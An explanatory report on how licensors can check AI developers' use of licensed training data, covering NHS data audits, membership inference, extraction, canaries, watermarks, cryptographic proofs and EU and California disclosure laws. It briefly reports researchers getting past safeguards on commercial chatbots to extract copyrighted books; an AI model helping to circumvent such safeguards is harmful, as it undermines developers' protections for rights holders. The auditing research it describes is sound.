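England's health service has a stronger system for the patient data it shares with universities, companies and local health bodies. Every recipient signs a framework contract, which sets out how it must handle the data. NHS England's *Contract and agreements* explains that this contract also gives NHS England the right to audit. Recipients must file a compliance report in the month before each annual review, according to NHS England's *Amendments, renewals or extensions*.

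The auditors check whether recipients are keeping to the contract and following their own policies. NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits* distinguishes failures from weaknesses that could lead to them, and notes that a breach of the agreement does not necessarily put anyone's privacy at risk. Every audit results in a formal report, and NHS England's *Data sharing audits 2026* (2026) says the reports are published monthly.

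One of the 2026 reports concerns a University of Oxford department that holds data on cancer patients. Over four days in May, auditors found that the department had breached its agreements in five ways, and NHS England (2026) lists the clause broken in each case. The department had processed data outside the UK without telling NHS England, but corrected this before the auditors finished. It had not audited the organisations to which it sublicensed the data or published a register of them, although its agreement required both. It also lacked a proper record of how it processed the data, and kept the information in several documents.

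The auditors rated the overall risk as medium. They looked at only a sample of the department's activities and conducted the interviews by video, so they could not see some of the physical security. The report also records the department's own confirmation that it used the data only for permitted purposes. A licensor auditing an AI developer would most want to verify that statement.

NHS England then checks whether the recipient has dealt with the findings. In 2025 it reviewed Our Future Health, a large medical research programme, found one point still unresolved and passed it to another team to monitor (NHS England, 2025).

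This system worked better than Facebook's because NHS England obtained the right to inspect before it released any data, and it routinely uses that right. Facebook only began asking where its users' data had gone after the data had spread. NHS England's auditors also check evidence as well as assurances, and publication lets outsiders judge the results. The audits cost money. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, lists a contract for auditing services in 2022 worth up to £450,000. The buyer was NHS Digital, which ran the audits at the time and had a legal duty to keep the data confidential. A publisher has no comparable duty to audit an AI developer.

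The audits have found breaches far more often than they have led to penalties. Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022) describes an investigation which found that hundreds of organisations had broken their agreements over seven years and that none had lost access to data as a result. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Imperial College London were among those with "high risk" breaches. NHS Digital said it had to weigh any suspension against the harm to patients, because without the data local health bodies could not commission services and the benefits of clinical trials might be lost.

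The campaign group medConfidential likewise complains that no recipient has faced a lasting sanction. It cites Harvey Walsh, a company that had already broken its contract when another audit, published in 2017, found what looked like at least four breaches of data protection law. A publisher that depends on an AI developer's fees could be just as reluctant to cut the developer off.

A contractual audit right may not extend to a company that obtains the data from a licensee. In one case, local health bodies gave Virgin Care, a private provider, identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission. The company kept the auditors out for several weeks and refused to delete the data. AI developers also pass data to contractors and subsidiaries, so a licensor would need each of them to accept the audit clause before receiving any data.

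NHS England can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the data on its own computers, where researchers analyse it in a "secure data environment". Under its *Terms and conditions* for this service, NHS England may audit how recipients use the environment, and it keeps its own records for at least seven years after the contract ends, so it depends less on the recipient's records. Most publishers could not copy this arrangement because they lack the computers to let a developer train a large model on their premises.

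## Testing a model for breaches of a licence

A licensor that cannot audit a developer, or doubts the records it receives, can look for traces of its data in the trained model. Training adjusts a model to predict its training text, so the model may predict that text unusually well or reproduce it. Such evidence could also help persuade a court to order an inspection.

Many tests use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Software feeds the text to the model and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Low probabilities mean a high loss. Anyone can calculate the loss of a model whose parameters are public, but closed chatbots generally return only the text they generate, not the probabilities needed for the calculation.

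### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. The tester needs the item and the model's loss on it. A low loss alone is weak evidence that the model trained on the item, because a model can predict a cliché well without having trained on that copy of it. For a stronger test, the tester trains reference models, some with the item and some without it, and checks which group the suspect model resembles.

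Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested methods for telling whether an item was in a model's training data in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and one billion parameters, which few licensors could afford to do. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test gives a random training item a higher score than a random item from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When a model trained once on each document, as is common, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553.

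Part of the reason is that one text among millions changes a model very little. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that texts overlap so much that the line between included and excluded texts blurs. Repetition makes detection easier. In one of Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model trained twice on half as much data. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) also finds that membership inference is much more effective on fine-tuned models. A licensor of question-and-answer pairs commissioned for fine-tuning therefore has a better chance of detecting a breach than a newspaper whose archive was used in pre-training.

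The more serious problem is false positives. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can calculate how often such a test would wrongly indicate that a commercial model was trained on a given item. The calculation requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the item, and outsiders cannot retrain it. Researchers have often estimated the error rate using texts published after the model's training data ends. But newer texts mention newer events, so the test may only be distinguishing old texts from new ones.

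A developer could also reword the material before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that rewording sharply reduced the performance of existing tests, and concluded that membership inference is not enough evidence by itself. They point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and Anthropic's admissions, without any technical analysis of its models.

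### Dataset inference

Dataset inference pools weak signals from many documents. The tester compares the licensor's documents with similar ones that the developer cannot have had, such as unpublished drafts. The usual statistic is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

Suppose that training on an article lowers the model's loss on it by a tenth of the standard deviation of loss across articles. With 100 articles in each group, the random error in the difference between the groups' average losses is larger than this effect, but with 10,000 in each, the effect is about seven times the random error.

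Pooling also makes every other difference between the groups easier to detect. If drafts are slightly rougher than finished articles, a model may predict them slightly worse whether or not it trained on the finished versions. With 10,000 of each, that small difference would look like overwhelming evidence that it had.

Publishing a text can also make a model better at predicting it, even if the model never trained on the text itself. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had not trained on the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about him. News articles have the same problem on a smaller scale, since other sites quote them.

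Two methods from 2025 make dataset inference easier to use. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) generates the comparison texts, which helps authors who have no unpublished drafts, although generated text may differ from theirs in ways unrelated to training. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) needs only the tokens a model produces. It fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and tests it on the rest, so it can work through a commercial service that lets customers fine-tune. The paper reports high detection rates with 5% false positives, which means that a licensor testing 20 innocent developers would, on average, wrongly accuse one of them.

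The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works without access to the model's probabilities, but it fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples. This could easily happen with a licensed archive, because developers filter the data they buy.

### Extraction of memorised text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. The tester supplies the opening of a passage and compares the model's continuation with the original. The tester then measures either the amount of matching text or the probability that the model would produce the original continuation.

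Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues used this method on four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1 they first had to get past the safeguards. They tried eleven books under copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. A tester would probably recover less from a single licensed article, which has far fewer copies online than *Harry Potter*.

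Long matches between a model's output and a licensed text are rarer than short ones, but they are much better evidence that the model was trained on the text, because short matches can be coincidences. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the open model OLMo 2 with 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model produced the next ten exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. When the test required 50 matching tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% for the training passages and almost zero for the newer ones.

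A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to text can detect memorisation without getting the model to produce the passage. Cooper and colleagues matched books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in the later book. By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. For *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, they found almost no memorised text. Failing to extract a book is therefore no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

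### Liu et al. and the meaning of "use"

Whether a text was in the training data can depend on how inclusion is defined. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues examined a common definition in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). It counts a text as included if the text shares a run of, say, 50 tokens with the data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages.

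Liu and colleagues looked for the origin of a random selection of these passages and found near-copies of all of them in the training data. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted anything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage. The new model still completed about 1% of the passages, which were simpler patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with exact copies on another open model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

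Cooper and colleagues disagree that this makes extraction unreliable. They count a near-copy as training data because the model did train on the content. This seems right for most purposes, but the parties have to write it into the contract. Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could deliberately train a model to complete a text without including in its training data any run of words that meets the definition.

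If a licence defines "use" by word overlap, a developer could train on altered copies and truthfully report that it had not used the archive. If the licence instead treats verbatim output as proof of use, a developer that deleted the archive could appear to be in breach because its model had learned passages quoted on other websites. A better definition would cover copying, altering or training on the delivered files and anything made from them, including paraphrases and translations. A separate clause can limit the model's output. Even with the wider definition, the developer's records may be the only evidence that a paraphrase came from the licensor's files.

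### Canaries and the rank test

Licensors control the copy they deliver, which gives them an advantage over authors whose work developers scrape. They can insert a canary, a unique string that lets them test later whether a model trained on that copy.

Suppose the licensor generates 1,000 random strings, picks one uniformly at random, and plants it in the archive. It keeps the other 999 secret. When the developer releases a model, the licensor calculates the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the planted string, that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

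This holds even if the model happens to give some strings a lower loss than others. If the model would always give string 412 the lowest loss, the licensor would make a false accusation only after drawing that string. In general, with N candidates, the chance that the planted string is among the k with the lowest loss is at most k/N. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence because the probability comes from the licensor's draw, so nobody needs to know how the model would have behaved with different training data.

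The licensor must choose the string at random, and the choice must not influence the rest of the training data. A meaningless string is suitable because people are unlikely to quote it. Before delivery, the licensor should also deposit the list and a hash of the chosen string with a third party, so that it cannot wait for the test results and then claim to have planted the top-ranked string. If it tests 20 unrelated models, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 2%. It can offset this by planting two strings, each drawn from a separate list of 1,000. The chance that both rank first in a model that trained on neither is one in a million.

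The licensor can also draw a different string for each buyer. If a company never bought the archive but its model ranks one buyer's string first, the data probably came through that buyer. The string is not on the licensor's website, so it distinguishes the licensed copy from a scraped one, which a test on the article's ordinary wording cannot do.

The rank test limits false accusations, but it can easily miss a breach. A string that appears only once will probably have no measurable effect on the model, so *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) relies on repeating each string many times. The test also requires the model's loss, which the developer of a closed model may not provide.

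### Data watermarks

A data watermark spreads the signal through ordinary wording. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a secret key selects words to favour and a language model paraphrases the documents to use those words slightly more often. A model trained on the paraphrases learns the same slight preference. The licensor compares its key with, for example, 999 unused keys, using the same rank test as before. Each buyer could receive a copy made with a different key.

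Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture containing invented documents. When watermarked text made up about 6% of the training tokens, the test separated the marked and unmarked cases perfectly. At the lowest exposure, about 0.05%, it did little better than guessing. The ten-million-article archive in the earlier example made up a similar share of the pre-training data, 0.07%. But it would contain billions of watermarked tokens, compared with about 71,000 in the experiment, so the test might work better on the archive than it did at the lowest exposure.

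*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a dataset watermark that can be detected using only text the model generates. Software edits the dataset so that 250 randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. The tester collects 20,000 answers from the model and checks whether those pairs appear together more often than other pairs. With a 5% limit on false positives, this method detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs on models with two to nine billion parameters. It also worked when marked text was less than 5% of the fine-tuning data.

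These experiments covered only fine-tuning, on sets of 1,000 test questions. An organisation like Epoch AI could use the method to check a promise not to train on its problems, although the 300 that OpenAI commissioned for FrontierMath might be too few.

Newspapers may be unwilling to let software reword their archives to add a watermark, and the buyer is paying for the original text. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) tests watermarks made of invented facts, which would be even less acceptable in journalism or science. A vendor of practice questions could probably accept small edits more easily.

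### Filtering, duplicates and leaks

Data cleaning can remove marks before training. A quality filter may delete a random string because it looks like a formatting error, and duplicate removal can delete the whole marked article. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that looks for exact and near-copies across all the sources in its training mixture and keeps whichever version ranks higher for source and quality.

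If duplicate removal keeps the scraped copy of an article and drops the licensed one, the mark is lost but the article stays in the training data. In the earlier example, duplicate removal dropped 200,000 of the 950,000 licensed articles, so a canary planted in 1,000 randomly chosen licensed articles would remain in about 790.

Software that looks for repeated passages, rather than repeated documents, could still remove the canary. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests changing a few tokens in each copy. With four changes in every 100 tokens, the AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and duplicate removal became much less likely to catch the string. The rank test would then need equally varied versions of all the other candidates.

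Filtering and duplicate removal make the test miss breaches, but a leak can lead the licensor to blame the wrong company. If somebody posts the marked copy online, a developer with no connection to the buyer may scrape it. The rank test would still show that the string was in the training data, but not how it got there. Revealing a canary in a lawsuit creates the same problem for tests of later models, because developers may train them on the court documents.

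### Proving what went into training

Tests on a finished model can at best show that something was in the training data. To show that something was absent, the developer needs to prove what data it used. It can start by giving an overseer a cryptographic commitment before training, such as a hash of the whole dataset combined with a secret random number, which commits it to that dataset without revealing the contents.

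The developer must then prove that the model came from that dataset. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for training. An honest developer can always produce the proof, but no developer can produce it for a model that the committed data would not have produced. The overseer learns nothing else about the model or the data. *ZKBoost* applies this to models built from decision trees, which are much simpler than language models.

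The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer also answers an auditor's later questions about the committed data and proves each answer. A licensor could ask whether a new model's dataset contained any article from an expired licence, and could rely on a "no". The question would still need a definition of a match, so the difficulty that Liu and colleagues found would remain.

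Such proofs take far too much computation to be practical for large models. The table combines figures from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| System | What the developer proves | Reported time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| VeriML | Training of a small image classifier | 16.7 seconds, against 1.5 seconds for the computation itself |
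| zkDL | Training of a network with 10 million parameters | Under a second for each batch of 64 examples |
| Kaizen | Training of VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes for each training step |
| zkLLMPoT | How a finished language model with 13 billion parameters performs on chosen text | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Published proofs of neural-network training seem to cover models of only up to about 10 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 70B has 7,000 times as many. At the speed of Kaizen, one such proof system, proving 100,000 training steps would take almost three years even for a small image classifier. The proof also reveals the training procedure, which developers often treat as a trade secret.

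In Liang and colleagues' system, which produced the 13-billion-parameter result in the last row, the developer commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it without revealing the parameters. This proves nothing about what the developer trained on, but it gives the auditor the number that the rank test needs and that developers of closed models usually withhold. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 candidate strings would take about 36 hours, although the prototype covers only the main operations. The auditor would also have to confirm that the committed model is the one the developer sells.

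Secure hardware is an alternative that avoids most of the extra computation a zero-knowledge proof requires. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which code and data they loaded, while the training itself runs almost normally. But the overseer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences against tampering. There seems to be little public evidence of how well this works across the thousands of chips in a large training run. With either method, the developer could still train another model elsewhere and not disclose it.

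### Which terms a licensor can check

| Contract term | From outside | With the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on verbatim text in an answer | Yes, by prompting the model | Yes, including the total across all users |
| No training on the data | A breach sometimes, compliance never | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Training of named models only | Sometimes, for models the developer has released | Yes, including internal models |
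| No resale | Sometimes, if each buyer's copy has its own mark | Partly, since the recipient also has records |
| No new training after the licence expires | Rarely, as a new model may inherit traces from an old one | Yes |
| A fee for each model or repetition | No | Yes |
| Lawful sources and consent | No | Yes, but often only with the supplier's records too |
| Deletion of every copy | No | Only for the copies that the records list |
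| Removal of everything the model learned from the data | No | No |

Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by questioning a model whether the people in its data agreed to be included.

To improve its chances of detecting a breach, a licensor could negotiate a contract that lets it mark each delivery, requires the developer to calculate the loss on a set number of texts for every model it releases, and forbids the developer to remove marks deliberately. This ban would reveal that marks exist, but an honest developer has no reason to look for them, and a dishonest one would probably suspect them anyway.

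## Data cards and disclosure laws

No test on a finished model can show whether the developer paid for its training data or had the consent of the people who created that data, so someone has to record these facts. Researchers and companies have been designing standard forms for this since 2018, and the European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data for a similar purpose.

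### Voluntary formats

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets" in 2018, taking the name from the datasheets that accompany electronic components. A dataset's creator answers questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who will maintain it. The answers are in prose and can run to many pages.

A data card is a structured summary of a dataset's origin, content, processing and intended uses. Google researchers designed the format in 2022, partly for readers with less time, and it puts an overview before the detail for specialists. The Dataset Nutrition Label, from 2018, is modelled on the labels on food packaging. Software can fill in part of it by calculating statistics from the data, such as the number of missing values.

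The format closest to a data licence comes from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. Its provenance standards define fields that accompany a dataset from one company to the next. The fields cover who issued the data, how the issuer obtained it, which licence applies and where to find the evidence of consent. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, mentions the alliance among several industry initiatives, but notes that AI developers still tend to keep their datasets secret.

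People often leave voluntary forms blank. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that a study of Hugging Face found only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent of a data card for a model. Yalta and Yalta (2026) point out in *Smart Data Portfolios* that even complete forms document datasets one at a time and give little guidance on how a developer should choose and combine them, which matters for large models.

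### A card for a licensed news archive

The card below describes an imaginary archive, using the figures from the earlier example of a publisher that delivers a million articles.

| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor | Northgate Media | Contract |
| Material covered | Staff and freelance articles from 1990 to 2023, but no agency reports | Contract |
| Permitted use | Training text models; no resale | Contract |
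| Term | Three years, then deletion of the files | Contract |
| Ownership | Northgate promises that it holds the rights | Contract for the promise, licensor for the evidence |
| Freelance writers' consent | Not recorded | Licensor |
| Delivery | 1,000,000 articles, with a hash of each file | Licensor's delivery manifest |
| Rejected articles | 50,000 with doubtful rights | Developer only |
| Duplicates | 200,000 matched scraped copies; the scraped copies were kept | Developer only |
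| Other filtering | Test questions removed; no check for hazardous material | Developer only |
| Models and stages | Model A, two passes in mid-training; not used in Model B | Developer only |
| Copies still held | Original files and one backup | Developer only |

The parties can fill in the contract fields on the day they sign, and these fields will seldom change. The developer's fields stay empty until it processes the data, and it has to add an entry for every new model. A biosecurity evaluator could therefore read a thorough-looking card that the licensor wrote alone and still not learn whether any model had been trained on the archive.

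The licence could require the developer to complete the card and send the licensor a copy after each training run. This would take little work if the developer already kept an ingestion record, and it would leave a second copy outside the developer's control. But the entries would still be the developer's own account of what it did. The developer could not fill in the row on freelance writers, because it does not have the information and the contract does not contain it. Northgate would have to search its own agreements with writers, some of them more than thirty years old.

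### The EU summary, field by field

The EU's AI Act requires developers to summarise their training content on an official form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), which has three parts. Kochetkov calls this summary the only routine source of information for rights holders who want to know whether a developer respected their wishes.

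Part 1 identifies the developer and the model, names any earlier model that the new one builds on, and gives the date the new model went on sale in the EU. The developer then ticks a size range for each kind of data. For text, the ranges are under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the largest corpus in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The developer also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the date it last collected data.

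Part 2 covers the sources, in six categories:

- **Public datasets (2.1).** The developer names and links to each large one. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that kind that it used. With 10 trillion tokens of public text, it need not name a dataset of less than 300 billion.
- **Private datasets from third parties (2.2).** The form separates data licensed by rights holders or their representatives (2.2.1) from other private data (2.2.2), such as a collection bought from a data broker.
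- **Scraped data (2.3).** The developer describes its crawlers and what they collected, and lists the main websites.
- **User data (2.4).** It states whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
- **Synthetic data (2.5).** It names the models that generated the data, if they are on the market, and gives some information about any that are not.
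- **Other sources (2.6).** A narrative description covers everything else, including scanned books and data that the developer paid people to label.

In Part 3, the developer describes how it respected opt-outs. EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights. The developer also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, but the form doesn't cover hazardous material that is legal. For example, a journal article on how a virus spreads would normally be lawful to publish, so the developer doesn't have to report whether it kept the article or filtered it out.

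The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary must cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. Developers don't have to report data used for retrieval or the proportions in which they mixed their sources. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary, normally every six months.

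### Less detail for licensed data

Section 2.2.1, on licensed data, has two fields. The developer states, yes or no, whether it has signed commercial licences with rights holders, and ticks the kinds of data the licences cover. The section on scraped data has nine fields, including one for optional comments. The licensing section is the only one in Part 2 without a comments box.

| | Licensed by rights holders | Other private data | Public datasets | Scraped data |
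|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names of sources | No | Main datasets, if publicly known | Large datasets | Top 10% of web domains by size |
| Description of the content | No | General, for datasets not publicly known | General, for smaller datasets | Comprehensive |
| Dates of collection | No | Optional | For some datasets, if known | Yes |
| How the developer got the data | No | No | Link to each large dataset | Names, purposes and behaviour of crawlers |

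Smaller companies may list fewer domains, either the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

If a developer scraped ten million articles from one newspaper's website, the site would almost certainly be among the top 10% of domains, so the newspaper's name would appear in the summary. If the developer licensed the same articles, it would only tick "Yes" and "Text", the same answers it would give for a licence covering a single pamphlet. A developer that replaced all its scraping with licences would therefore comply with the law while publishing much less about where its data came from.

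According to the notice, licensed data requires only "limited disclosure" because the rights holders are parties to the agreements and so already know about them. This reasoning works for a publisher that wants to know whether a developer uses its work, but not for an evaluator, a person named in an article, or a freelance writer whose publisher signed the deal. The template treats aggregators as representatives of rights holders if they are allowed to license works collectively, so many of the people who made the licensed material will not be parties to the agreements.

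The boundary between the two kinds of private data also produces odd results. Reddit does not own its users' posts. If it doesn't count as its users' representative either, its licences belong in section 2.2.2, where developers must name the main publicly known datasets. A developer might then have to name Reddit but not News Corp, although both have announced their deals.

Blankvoort and colleagues scored the first five summaries they could find, using 242 checks. One was for Bria 3.2, an image generator whose developer, Bria AI, reports training only on licensed data. The summary scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness. They note that licensed data "requires relatively little disclosure through the template", and their method skips questions that do not apply. The high scores show that Bria completed the form properly, which it could do without naming any licensor.

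### The code of practice

The Commission also published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, unlike the mandatory template. Developers may sign only some of its chapters. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The copyright chapter is mostly about scraping. Signatories promise to respect paywalls, obey robots.txt and keep their crawlers off known piracy sites. They also promise to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give rights holders a way to complain. None of these commitments requires a developer to buy licences or describe the ones it has.

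The transparency chapter is more useful for licensed data. It includes a documentation form that developers keep for the authorities instead of publishing. On the form, developers explain how they obtained the rights to data that third parties collected, unless the public summary already explains this. Their answer could refer to the contracts that section 2.2.1 leaves out, but only an authority with the power to request the form would see it.

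### What developers have published in Europe

The duty to publish a summary of training data took effect in August 2025, but the largest developers were slow to comply. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of training data in the documents released with new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Two months later, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported much the same.

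Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin found 39 that week. Their report, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for a list. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not give the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. The summaries were also hard to find, because each company puts them in a different place. The group's tally, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with another 46 models that appear to need one. The group gave its best grades mainly to small open projects such as Apertus.

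OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a large developer may say about its licences. The template allows only a yes or no answer about commercial licences, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other". In a comments field it also added, the company says it enters into "broad partnerships", which may include rights to display content to users or access to private material such as archives. The comment leaves unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on any partner's archive. Readers of the trade press know more, since Jia and colleagues list 24 public deals in which OpenAI is the buyer.

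OpenAI may have had a legal reason to avoid a plain "Yes". US courts deciding whether training is fair use consider its effect on the market for the work. Kochetkov notes that the court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) recognised a market for licensing training data and rejected the fair use defence. If a developer describes its deals as training licences, other copyright owners can more easily argue that such a market exists. OpenAI has not given this as its reason, and Anthropic answered "Yes" even though it has also relied on fair use.

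Other answers in OpenAI's summary are also difficult to interpret. It lists kinds of website, such as patent repositories and legal resources, where the template asks for domain names. It gives the crawling period as about March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015. The earlier date may refer to the age of the pages or to someone else's crawl. The summary confirms that OpenAI's vendors create data and that experienced professionals produced examples of real office work, but it doesn't name the vendors or give any quantities.

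The Dublin researchers complain that Google publishes one document for a whole family of models, even where the models differ considerably, so readers cannot connect particular data to a particular model. Anthropic publishes a separate summary for each model, so readers can see what changed. But the researchers found nothing in Anthropic's summaries about the domains it had scraped. That information would be relevant to Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking its users' comments. The tracker gives all three companies C or C+ for transparency, and between C and D+ for usefulness.

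The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Dublin researchers, citing the news site Euractiv, write that the office is examining whether the summaries comply with the law. An incomplete summary can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

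The office has limited staff for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). According to the Commission's notice, the office will not check whether a developer used specific works. It can therefore object to a box on OpenAI's form that is not in the template, but it will not use the summary to find out which archives OpenAI trained on.

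### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including whether they "were purchased or licensed by the developer". The summary must also list the sources or owners of the datasets. Read strictly, this might require developers to name licensors, but the word "or" lets them describe their sources without naming an owner.

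Lawmakers weakened the bill's wording as it passed through the legislature. Shen and colleagues trace how, after objections about trade secrets and feasibility, lawmakers replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges instead of exact figures, and limited the law to generative AI. California also provides no form, so each company chooses its own format.

OpenAI's statement under the law mentions "data that we partner with third parties to access", alongside public, user-provided and synthetic data. OpenAI could have bought the third-party data, licensed it or received it in exchange for something else. Google's statement is similarly short and covers all its generative AI, from search and advertising to YouTube and Gemini. Google says its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which is true of almost any large collection, so copyright owners learn nothing from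 it. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and gave no details of individual datasets.

xAI sued California in December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that its choice of datasets, their size and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them would take its property without compensation. It also claimed that the law was too vague and compelled it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly to show that AB 2013 would expose them. The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

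xAI has since published an EU summary for its model Grok 4.5. According to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, the company reported using all six of the template's categories of source and ticked the largest size range for text, images, audio and video. It can no longer claim that these facts are secret. It could still argue that the proportions of its mixture are, because the EU form doesn't ask for them.

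The trade-secret argument is stronger for some parts of a licence than for others. A rival could learn something valuable from the prices, or from a list of the obscure archives a developer had bought. But the parties have already announced many of the largest deals. If a law required developers to name every licensor whose deal is public, competitors would not learn of any deal they didn't already know about, and readers would at least learn which of those deals had supplied data to a particular model.

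### Bills in Congress and the UK report

Two US bills would go further than AB 2013. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer for records identifying the works it trained on, if they believe in good faith that theirs were among them. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume it had copied the owner's work unless it proved otherwise. That presumption would give developers a reason to keep an ingestion record. The CLEAR Act, introduced in February 2026, would require developers to file a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data with the US Copyright Office before releasing a model. Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse if they are not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

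The British government published a report on copyright and AI in March 2026, as a 2025 law required. The government no longer favoured its earlier proposal to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. It planned to develop good practice on transparency with industry and keep the case for legislation under review, so British law still does not require developers to publish a summary of their training data.

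### Three gaps, and whether a licence would narrow them

Shen and colleagues find three gaps in laws of this kind. The specification gap is between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose, the enforcement gap is between its requirements and their enforcement, and the impact gap is between disclosure and any change in behaviour. Much of their evidence comes from American food labels, which advocates of "nutrition facts" for AI often cite as a model.

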